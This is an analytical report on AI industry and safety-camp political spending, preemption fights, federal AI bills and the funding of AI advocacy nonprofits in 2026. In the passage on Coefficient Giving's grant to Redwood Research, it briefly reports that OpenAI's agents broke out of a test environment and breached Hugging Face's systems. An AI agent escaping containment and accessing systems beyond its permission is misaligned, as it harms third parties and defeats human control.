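| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | $37.6 million to December 2026 |
| Public First's two party arms | $29.2 million to September 2026 | $26.4 million to 1 December 2026 |
| Meta's committees | at least $65 million | $1.9 million to June 2026 |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future's organisers gave much higher totals. They said they had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but the group's FEC report for that year shows $50.3 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 they were claiming more than $140 million for the whole network.

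Koltai attributes a figure of $125 million to FEC filings, but the lower total fits the rest of the accounts better. The lead committee had paid out about $52 million by early November and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which implies it received about $75 million. Citation Needed gives $75.1 million for that committee.

Part of the gap is probably money that donors had promised but not yet given, or never gave. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million because the subject had become "so much of a distraction". The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose income is not public.

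Some of the spending is also hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

#### Anthropic's restricted gift

The spending totals for Public First combine figures from two pages of Transformer's campaign finance tracker, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. Most of the two committees' money came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

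Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, in two gifts. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the first would back candidates. Two months later, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, Anthropic disclosed that it had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggested that the misunderstanding had helped Public First look like a match for its rival, Leading the Future, and called the group "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". That judgement did not hold up, because Public First's committees went on to spend about 70% as much on candidates as Leading the Future did.

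Despite the restriction, Anthropic's $40 million can allow Public First Action to spend more on elections. A 501(c)(4) must normally keep election work below half of its spending, so if the group spends the $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly as much of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic employees also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists six who gave a total of $3.15 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calling Public First "Anthropic-backed" is therefore fair, but outsiders cannot tell who paid for most of its advertising.

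#### Meta's reserve

Meta has concentrated on state governments. It put $65 million into committees to support state candidates friendly to the technology industry, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed the two largest committees, with $45 million and $20 million, as dormant in June. Two others had spent $1.9 million in Texas and Illinois. Meta may have spent more since then, but even if it has not, state legislators know the money is available.

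### Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the Assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. According to CNBC, the network opposed him largely because he had wanted a tougher RAISE Act than the one that became law. Leading the Future supported that final version, which Governor Hochul had weakened.

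Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million to support him. Fortune (2026) puts total spending in his favor at $19 million, and City & State (2026) cites Politico's tally of about $18 million. Both totals include spending by other committees, such as one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

Bores lost on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher's views were not very different. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

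The result also does not show that the $8.2 million defeated Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. Encode campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act, so Calvin had an interest in saying this. The $15 million or more in advertising that supported Bores could also explain his rise. Lasher might have won without any AI money in the race.

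The attack may still have deterred other legislators, but the evidence so far suggests it did not. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate while criticising AI super PACs.

### What the results can prove

CNBC found that by the end of June, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records reflect how the networks chose candidates more than their power, because a network can raise its success rate by backing favourites. The share of money spent on winners is a better comparison. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* found that 54% of all outside money in the 2026 congressional primaries backed the eventual nominee. White's *Election results* put the share at 72% for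 cryptocurrency and AI super PACs combined, in the primaries for 88 seats. That is better than average, but much of it may again reflect the choice of races.

The networks then largely avoided close races. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the donors had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Donors also have a reason to back candidates in safe seats, who will almost certainly be in Congress to remember the help.

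Leading the Future's committees made the industry's biggest bet on a competitive race, spending about $5 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

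These losses don't show that voters rejected AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress and Republican groups with no connection to AI also did badly. In decided general-election races, only 3% of the money spent by SLF PAC, a Republican Senate super PAC, backed a winner, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate. Leading the Future had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, so the swing to Democrats was bound to hurt its record. Anger about data centres probably contributed to the losses, as Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, but the swing was large enough to hide any effect of AI money, whether it helped or hurt candidates.

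### The moratorium that the Senate removed

The two networks disagree most about preemption. It had already failed in Congress once before either network existed.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Special rules protect budget bills from a filibuster in the Senate, but only if their provisions concern money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. On 29 June he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version. It would have exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not unduly burden AI.

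Child-safety groups and conservative activists objected that this condition would cancel the exemptions. Blackburn dropped the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July.

| Opponents | What they did | Connection to votes |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Abandoned the compromise and co-wrote the amendment that removed the moratorium | Direct |
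| Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican | Said she had not noticed the clause when she voted for the bill, and would oppose it if it came back | Direct, in a House that had passed the bill by one vote |
| Josh Hawley, a Republican senator | Promised to work with Democrats to remove the clause | Direct |
| 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | Wrote to the Republican leaders of both chambers | Probable, since they made it easier for Republicans to oppose their leaders |
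| 40 attorneys general and 260 state legislators from both parties | Wrote to Congress | Hard to connect to a particular vote |
| Child-safety groups and creative workers | Attacked the compromise | Probable, since Blackburn gave the same reasons |
| Safety nonprofits and rights groups | Lobbied and organised letters | Hard to connect to a particular vote |

Opposition to the moratorium was narrower than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove it once his deal had collapsed, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republicans to remove it, so the outcome depended on a handful of people. Blackburn was the most important of them, and she explained her change of mind by citing concerns about children, creators and conservatives. She also had a 2024 Tennessee law to defend, which protects musicians' voices from AI imitation.

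Safety nonprofits had opposed the moratorium, but so had almost everyone else outside the industry. Greene came closest to the nonprofits' reasoning when she said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, though she objected mainly to the loss of state power. The nonprofits were part of the winning coalition, but nothing in the public record suggests that the moratorium would have survived without them.

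### From the defence bill to December 2026

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the vote. That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and President Trump supported the idea. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose it, and Republican governors including Sanders and Florida's Ron DeSantis objected again. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on attaching preemption to the defence bill in early December. Much the same coalition had defeated the industry again, even though the industry now had a funded super PAC.

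Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. The states could keep their laws unless a court ruled otherwise, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. That exception suggests that the White House had learned from Blackburn's revolt.

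Candidates who had opposed preemption could now attract money for having done so. Reuters reported that Public First Action backed Blackburn in her campaign for governor of Tennessee. The support rewarded a position she already held, so it cannot explain her vote in 2025, but it might make the next senator in her position less afraid of the industry.

By the time the draft Great American AI Act revived preemption in June 2026, the networks' stated positions had moved closer together. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC that his group did not oppose state laws and pointed to its support for the final RAISE Act. According to WYSU (2026), Public First Action "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Its head, Brad Carson, accepted that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The two groups disagreed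 about how strong a federal law must be before it replaces state laws.

Scalise said in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's AI work in the House, said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general override of state AI laws, and none of the three leading proposals would override a stronger state law.

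### The three proposals in Congress

In a December comparison, Hashim, Irwin and Ford found that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the bill that Anthropic circulated privately.

| Proposal | Distinctive duties or powers | State laws |
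|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Lori Trahan revised it in November | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from House members of both parties | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to outsiders through unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stronger ones survive |
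| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Outside evaluators who need no licence; the government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it can block a model | Some overridden |

The idea of a power to block models could have come from several sources, including the licences that Senator Blumenthal and OpenAI favoured in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 submission to the White House. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block" models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is closest to the licensing idea, which Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed, so the company cannot easily claim credit for that clause.

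The liability clause in the SAFE AI draft resembles the one safety nonprofits lost when Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. But the federal clause targets unintended actions by models, so the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 explain it more directly than the Californian bill does.

In September 2026, twenty organisations sent Senate leaders a letter demanding compulsory independent audits, the closest request on record to government evaluators inside companies. Independent auditors are not government evaluators, so the sponsors may have taken the idea of government evaluators from other industries. Even more groups could claim credit for the clause on the pace of AI development, including the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

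All three proposals would leave states free to pass stricter laws, as the September letter demanded. This is the clearest gain for the safety nonprofits that signed the letter, but they share it with rights groups and with the state officials and Republicans who had defeated preemption twice. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding, government-set safety standards that the letter also demanded. Trahan said her side had worked through Public Knowledge's criticisms, but her statement does not show which words changed.

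None of the three gives Leading the Future the single national rulebook it campaigned for. Schiff's bill and the text of the SAFE AI draft came out only in early December, so each camp's earlier demands are a better guide to its position than its first reactions.

According to Citation Needed, Public First's Republican arm spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who joined two Democrats in releasing the outline of the SAFE AI Act. A critic could say that the safety network bought a sponsor, but the network also looks for candidates who already agree with it. Showing that the money changed her mind would require evidence of her views on AI before the network chose her. The same problem arises with Leading the Future's spending on friendly members.

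### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to people in Congress. Researchers can now read the wording a company proposed in private talks, which submissions and press statements rarely include.

The October draft was weaker than Anthropic's public position in at least one respect. In July the company had called for a way to slow or block models that posed a "serious risk" of catastrophic harm. The draft would have required the government to convince a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and by the time officials can prove that, the developer may already have released the model. Anthropic had also called for independent evaluation of dangerous models. The draft provided for evaluators but did not require them to be licensed, so a developer might be able to choose a lenient one.

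Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to an October report in The Next Web. They also criticized its override of some state laws. Anthropic, which wrote the draft, replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The rewritten text would show whether the criticism changed the bill.

The override clause was awkward for Anthropic because the company had given $40 million to Public First Action, which fights preemption. The group objects only to overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards, and Anthropic could argue that its bill provided them, so the two positions did not strictly conflict. The advocates complained that the bill's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had also praised SB 53 in 2025 and said in July 2026 that it supported the new state transparency laws, so a broad override could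 have displaced rules it had helped to pass.

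## Who pays the nonprofits

Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, so anyone can ask whether the group's demands suit the company. Most of the money behind AI advocacy is harder to trace. An American charity must publish its tax return, Form 990, which lists the grants it makes, but it can remove its donors' names from the public copy, so researchers usually start with the funders' records. Several large foundations publish databases of their grants, and a private foundation's tax return also shows who funded it and what it has invested in. Money from donor-advised funds, the likely source of Horizon's largest 2024 grants, is difficult to trace because the funds need not name the original donor.

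### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI. It has spent more than $580 million on this work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, own their wealth separately from Coefficient and give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient's staff (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*).

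Open Philanthropy's ties to the leading labs began in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's page about the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and now works there too. *Coefficient Giving*, a copy of Wikipedia's article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Karnofsky as one of Coefficient's five directors.

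Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit, which they did not name, so that they would not profit personally. The transfer answers the charge that Moskovitz pays for AI warnings to make himself richer, but a financial link remains because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

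Coefficient funds many of the groups in the AI debate. It gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023, and it helped start Horizon and Georgetown's CSET. Its largest recent grant to a technical group may be the $36.6 million it awarded to Redwood Research in November 2025. Redwood studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers.

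OpenAI let Redwood examine its worst incident, even though Redwood's main funder has family and financial ties to OpenAI's closest rival. It may have trusted Redwood to be fair, or found few other people with the right skills.

### Tallinn, Musk and Buterin

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has invested in AI companies and donated to people who warn about them. He backed DeepMind before Google bought it and led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. Fortune (2020) described him as an early backer of OpenAI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge University.

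Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a machine-made copy of that list, shows $289,000 from Tallinn to the Center for AI Safety in 2025. It also lists $170,000 for a Cornell lab that studies fairness in AI and $189,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Most of Tallinn's money goes to people who agree with him about extinction, but some goes to people who don't.

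The Future of Life Institute is unusual in that a single gift covers nearly all its costs. Elon Musk gave about $10 million in 2015 for its first research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that its developers had sent him as a marketing stunt. InfluenceWatch, a conservative database of advocacy groups, values the gift at $665.8 million, while Buterin puts it at about $500 million. Selling a large holding of such an asset lowers its price, which could explain the gap. In 2023 the institute raised only $624,714, of which $600,000 came from one person, and covered the rest of its costs from Buterin's gift.

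Future of Life Institute's *Finances* gives the institute's spending for 2025 as $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on its own staff. The institute is therefore a major funder itself, as The Future Society's entry in the EU register also showed. It says it refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's AI business. It also says that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that Tallinn, one of its five directors, is bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

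That disclosure covers Tallinn's donations, but his investments matter more, because a director who owns part of an AI company has a financial interest in AI rules even if he stops donating to the institute.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its shares could soon pay for far more AI advocacy than Coefficient has. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the promised money into several pools:

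| Pool | Size | Who decides | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | Anthropic, which wholly owns the fund | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | about $23 billion at $95 a share | Employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | about $53 billion at $95 a share | Employees choose, the company pays | With the staff gifts |
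| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $112 billion at the $83 offer price | The founders | After a lock-up of up to a year |

The founders' pledge is the least certain because it is voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing. All the totals also depend on the share price. The fund's stake rose from about $74 billion on 23 November to roughly $100 billion by 4 December, when Fortune reported the shares about 45% above the offer price.

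Anthropic's matching of employee donations matters most for judging a nonprofit's independence. The company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee gives a safety nonprofit 100 shares, worth $8,764 at $87.64 a share, Anthropic adds 300, worth $26,292, and so pays for three-quarters of the gift. Groups that refuse company money, as the Future of Life Institute does, will have to decide whether to accept matched shares. Many gifts will pass through donor-advised funds, so some recipients may not know how much came from Anthropic.

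Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI policy, since many of the staff care more about global health or animal welfare. But 1% of the staff pledges and matches would be about $760 million, more than Coefficient has spent on AI risk in total, according to the Chronicle.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. Under that promise, the fund could not make another gift like the $40 million for Public First Action, but it could still make grants for research, fellowships or journalism, which can also shape policy. The promise does not cover gifts by staff or founders, and Anthropic employees have already given millions to super PACs.

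Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and predicts that it will handle much of the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is accurate for now, because most of what Coefficient has given away came from Facebook shares, but it could become less accurate within a year or two. TNW also warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for outside scrutiny of AI just when there was more reason for it.

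### Think tanks and advocacy groups that industry funds

Companies usually fund groups directly, and their stake in the rules is more obvious. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that campaigns on corporate power, traces these payments in the EU. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF offshoot, claimed in 2021 that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft help to fund Allied for Startups. Apple is the main funder of ACT | The App Association, which says it represents small developers.

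During the negotiations on the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations in the name of a list of small businesses. When journalists called the businesses, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the council, and Google paid for its European work.

The groups deny that their funders determine what they say. ITIF told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money, and that it had sometimes criticised them. ACT said that its sponsors have no authority over its positions, although former employees had told Bloomberg that Apple played the dominant role in setting those positions. SOMO replies that a think tank can be sincere and still owe its prominence to a company that likes its conclusions. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to the groups that Moskovitz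 and Tallinn fund.

SOMO's history of the AI Act shows the limits of such evidence. SOMO reports that 37 of the 56 members of the Commission's 2018 expert group on AI represented the technology industry, and that nine of the academic and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. It blames the group's make-up for the Act's reliance on technical standards. But the EU has regulated products through standards since the 1980s, so Commission officials might well have chosen that method even if the group had included no companies.

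### Who funds the rights groups

Rights groups depend mostly on foundations. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from several foundations and pays groups to work on EU AI policy. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that puts people first. Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, so technology money also supports critics of the industry. Article 19, which lobbied on the AI Act, has long relied on government aid agencies, including that of Sweden, whose government helped negotiate the Act.

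Some rights groups take company money too. Google and Microsoft have long been donors to the Center for Democracy and Technology, which publishes its donor list. Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, and Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, and both companies were early supporters.

| Group | Camp | Important funders | Funders' stake in AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
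| Future of Life Institute | Safety | Buterin; earlier Musk and Tallinn | Musk owns an AI company; Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
| Center for AI Safety | Safety | Coefficient Giving, Tallinn | Anthropic shares |
| Redwood Research | Safety | Coefficient Giving | Anthropic shares |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Rights | Foundations, technology companies | Direct, for the companies |
| European Digital Rights | Rights | Mainly foundations | Little or none |
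| ITIF | Industry | Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and others | Direct |
| ACT \| The App Association | Industry | Apple | Direct |

The companies have the most direct stake, since a rule can raise their costs as soon as it takes effect. The safety donors' stake is less direct but may be worth more money. On this evidence, the foundation-funded rights groups look the most independent of AI companies, though they still have to please the foundations.

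### The capture argument

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the argument against the safety camp. He wrote that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for the wave of state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* treats the exchange as part of a wider fight over whether states may regulate AI.

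The argument has several steps, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that regulation has fixed costs. If a law requires audits and safety staff costing $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. A law that imposes the same requirements on both therefore protects the larger company.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things once people have downloaded the model's weights. Rules that make developers responsible for later misuse will therefore weigh most on Meta, Mistral and other publishers of open models, and on the start-ups that build on those models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, would have fewer competitors.

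Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, claimed in September 2026 that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares and was the main funder of a network that publicises AI dangers and offers to measure them. He argued that the network depends too heavily on Anthropic's survival to judge the company fairly, and concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). But by his own account, the money comes from a shareholder's charity, not from the company. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. The weaker claim that a nonprofit has a reason to go easy on Anthropic if its funder holds Anthropic shares does not depend on Bass's figures.

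Buterin's warning is more interesting because he is the safety camp's largest donor. In early 2026 he said that the Future of Life Institute had moved from research towards political campaigning and that he no longer felt closely aligned with it. According to Particle News's summary, he fears that big-budget lobbying could lead to a ban on open models and leave one favoured company in control. He prefers to fund open defensive technology, such as secure hardware and early pandemic detection. He doesn't sell a rival model, so there is much less reason to suspect his motives than Sacks's.

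#### The opposite charge

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) also think that companies use safety to influence the law, but that the result is too little regulation. Following the legal scholar Tim Wu, they distinguish technology that helps a company avoid an existing law, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright law, from technology that helps to change future law. They place open models, safety evaluations and automated alignment techniques (ways of making a model follow its developer's intentions) in the second group.

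Their best example is evaluations. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. When a legislator proposes to make testing compulsory, the same companies say the science is too young. OpenAI called the evaluation of AI risks "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. In his 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Dario Amodei wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then follows, some of it funded by the companies, and legislators have a reason to wait as long as the science is unfinished. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all contribute to an AI Safety Fund that pays independent researchers to work on evaluations.

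Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail, and they show more about how safety claims can be used than about what anyone intended. In his letter, Amodei also asked for a looser law rather than no law. A year later Anthropic supported SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them, though Yew and Judge could fairly answer that the companies still write the plans.

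Yew and Judge's account and Sacks's can't both be right about the same clause. On SB 1047, Anthropic's requests in July 2024 weakened the bill, which fits Yew and Judge. On the proposed federal moratorium on state laws, Anthropic lobbied against the rest of the industry and for the states' power to regulate, which fits Sacks better.

### The replies

Defenders of the safety camp point out that the leading labs do not act as if they expect to gain from safety rules. OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the safety camp, described large parts of the industry fighting even that narrow bill "with all their might". Believers in the capture argument can reply that only Anthropic benefits, but such rules would give it little advantage over Google and OpenAI, its actual competitors, because they can afford any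 audit that Anthropic can.

The laws that passed also spare the small companies in the fixed-cost argument, since SB 53 and the EU Act both reserve their heaviest duties for the largest developers or models. The argument is stronger against licensing, which Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed and OpenAI supported in 2023. It also applies to the MONITOR Act's approval requirement if a start-up builds a model powerful enough to need approval. The worry remains reasonable for open models, because their publishers, whatever their size, find it harder to meet a duty to prevent misuse.

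Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety by 2015. Anthropic began in 2021, so owning its shares cannot have caused its investors' earlier worry about AI, though the shares can help pay to spread that worry. The order of events supports the simpler explanation that Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic because they were already worried about AI and thought its founders shared the concern. They could still become less critical of the company after investing in it.

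### What funded groups did

Motives are hard to observe, but positions are on record. If funders control the groups they pay, the groups should rarely oppose them.

| Group | The funder's interest | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Coefficient's founders held Anthropic shares | Co-sponsored SB 1047 with a new state regulator, which Anthropic asked legislators to remove |
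| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn had invested in Anthropic | Called for a six-month pause in 2023 and a moratorium on uncontrollable systems in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Buterin disliked its political work | Continued it |
| The Future Society | The Future of Life Institute supplied about 18% of its 2023 budget | Proposed the separate category for advanced models that the institute opposed |
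| Center for Democracy and Technology | Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination made optional in the EU code | Criticised the draft that made it optional |
| ACT \| The App Association | Apple's compliance with the Digital Markets Act was under review | Praised Apple's compliance |

The safety groups' record is mixed evidence of their independence, because some of their positions suited one funder while hurting another. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter the same month he registered his own AI company, which would have had time to catch up if the others had stopped. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety and gave Musk's company a D, which suggests that his early gifts had earned him little loyalty. Anthropic ranked first, which a critic could cite as a sign of favoritism, although a defender could reply that it got only a C+.

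Buterin cannot use his donation to control the Future of Life Institute, because he gave it without conditions and the institute has sold the coins. Ergin reports in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy* that Buterin objects to the institute's political and regulatory work, but the institute has kept lobbying. A group that needs a new grant from Coefficient every two years is less able to defy its funder. The Center for AI Safety's support for SB 1047 is therefore better evidence of independence than anything the institute has done since 2021.

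Industry-funded groups sometimes go against their funders too. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that later helped with the EU code, has large technology companies among its members. In 2021 its researchers publicly rejected the Center for Data Innovation's €31 billion estimate, which drew on CEPS's own work, saying it applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI in general.

In 2017 a team that studied monopolies lost their jobs at New America, a Washington think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Two months earlier the team's leader, Barry Lynn, had praised an EU fine on Google. New America said that he had broken its standards of openness, and Google denied asking for his removal. Whatever the reason, the episode could have discouraged researchers at other think tanks from criticising donors.

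#### Silence

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million when OpenAI was a charity, so it had as good a reason as anyone to object when OpenAI moved towards becoming a conventional company. It does not appear to have joined the public campaign against the change, and its silence is much harder to interpret than opposition would be. It may have feared OpenAI, or it may have been following legal advice, since a large early donor could become a witness in the lawsuits. The capture argument implies that a funder with Anthropic shares would have joined the campaign, because it would gain from trouble at OpenAI.

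Groups also stay silent on issues that are not their priority. No public evidence shows safety nonprofits defending the discrimination clause in the EU code, yet Google and Microsoft, which wanted it removed, were not their main funders. Anyone who treats a group's silence as evidence that its funders control it has to show that the group would normally have spoken on that subject.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

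OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit over its move away from its nonprofit origins to ask its critics who funded them. It suspected that he or other competitors were behind some of the groups that opposed the move. In early August 2025 it served subpoenas on Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53, and on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. On 19 August a process server came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

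OpenAI had some grounds for asking about the groups' funding. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block its restructuring, and a secret payment from Musk would have been relevant to the case. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told critics that the subpoenas were an ordinary way to preserve evidence and look for conflicts of interest. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

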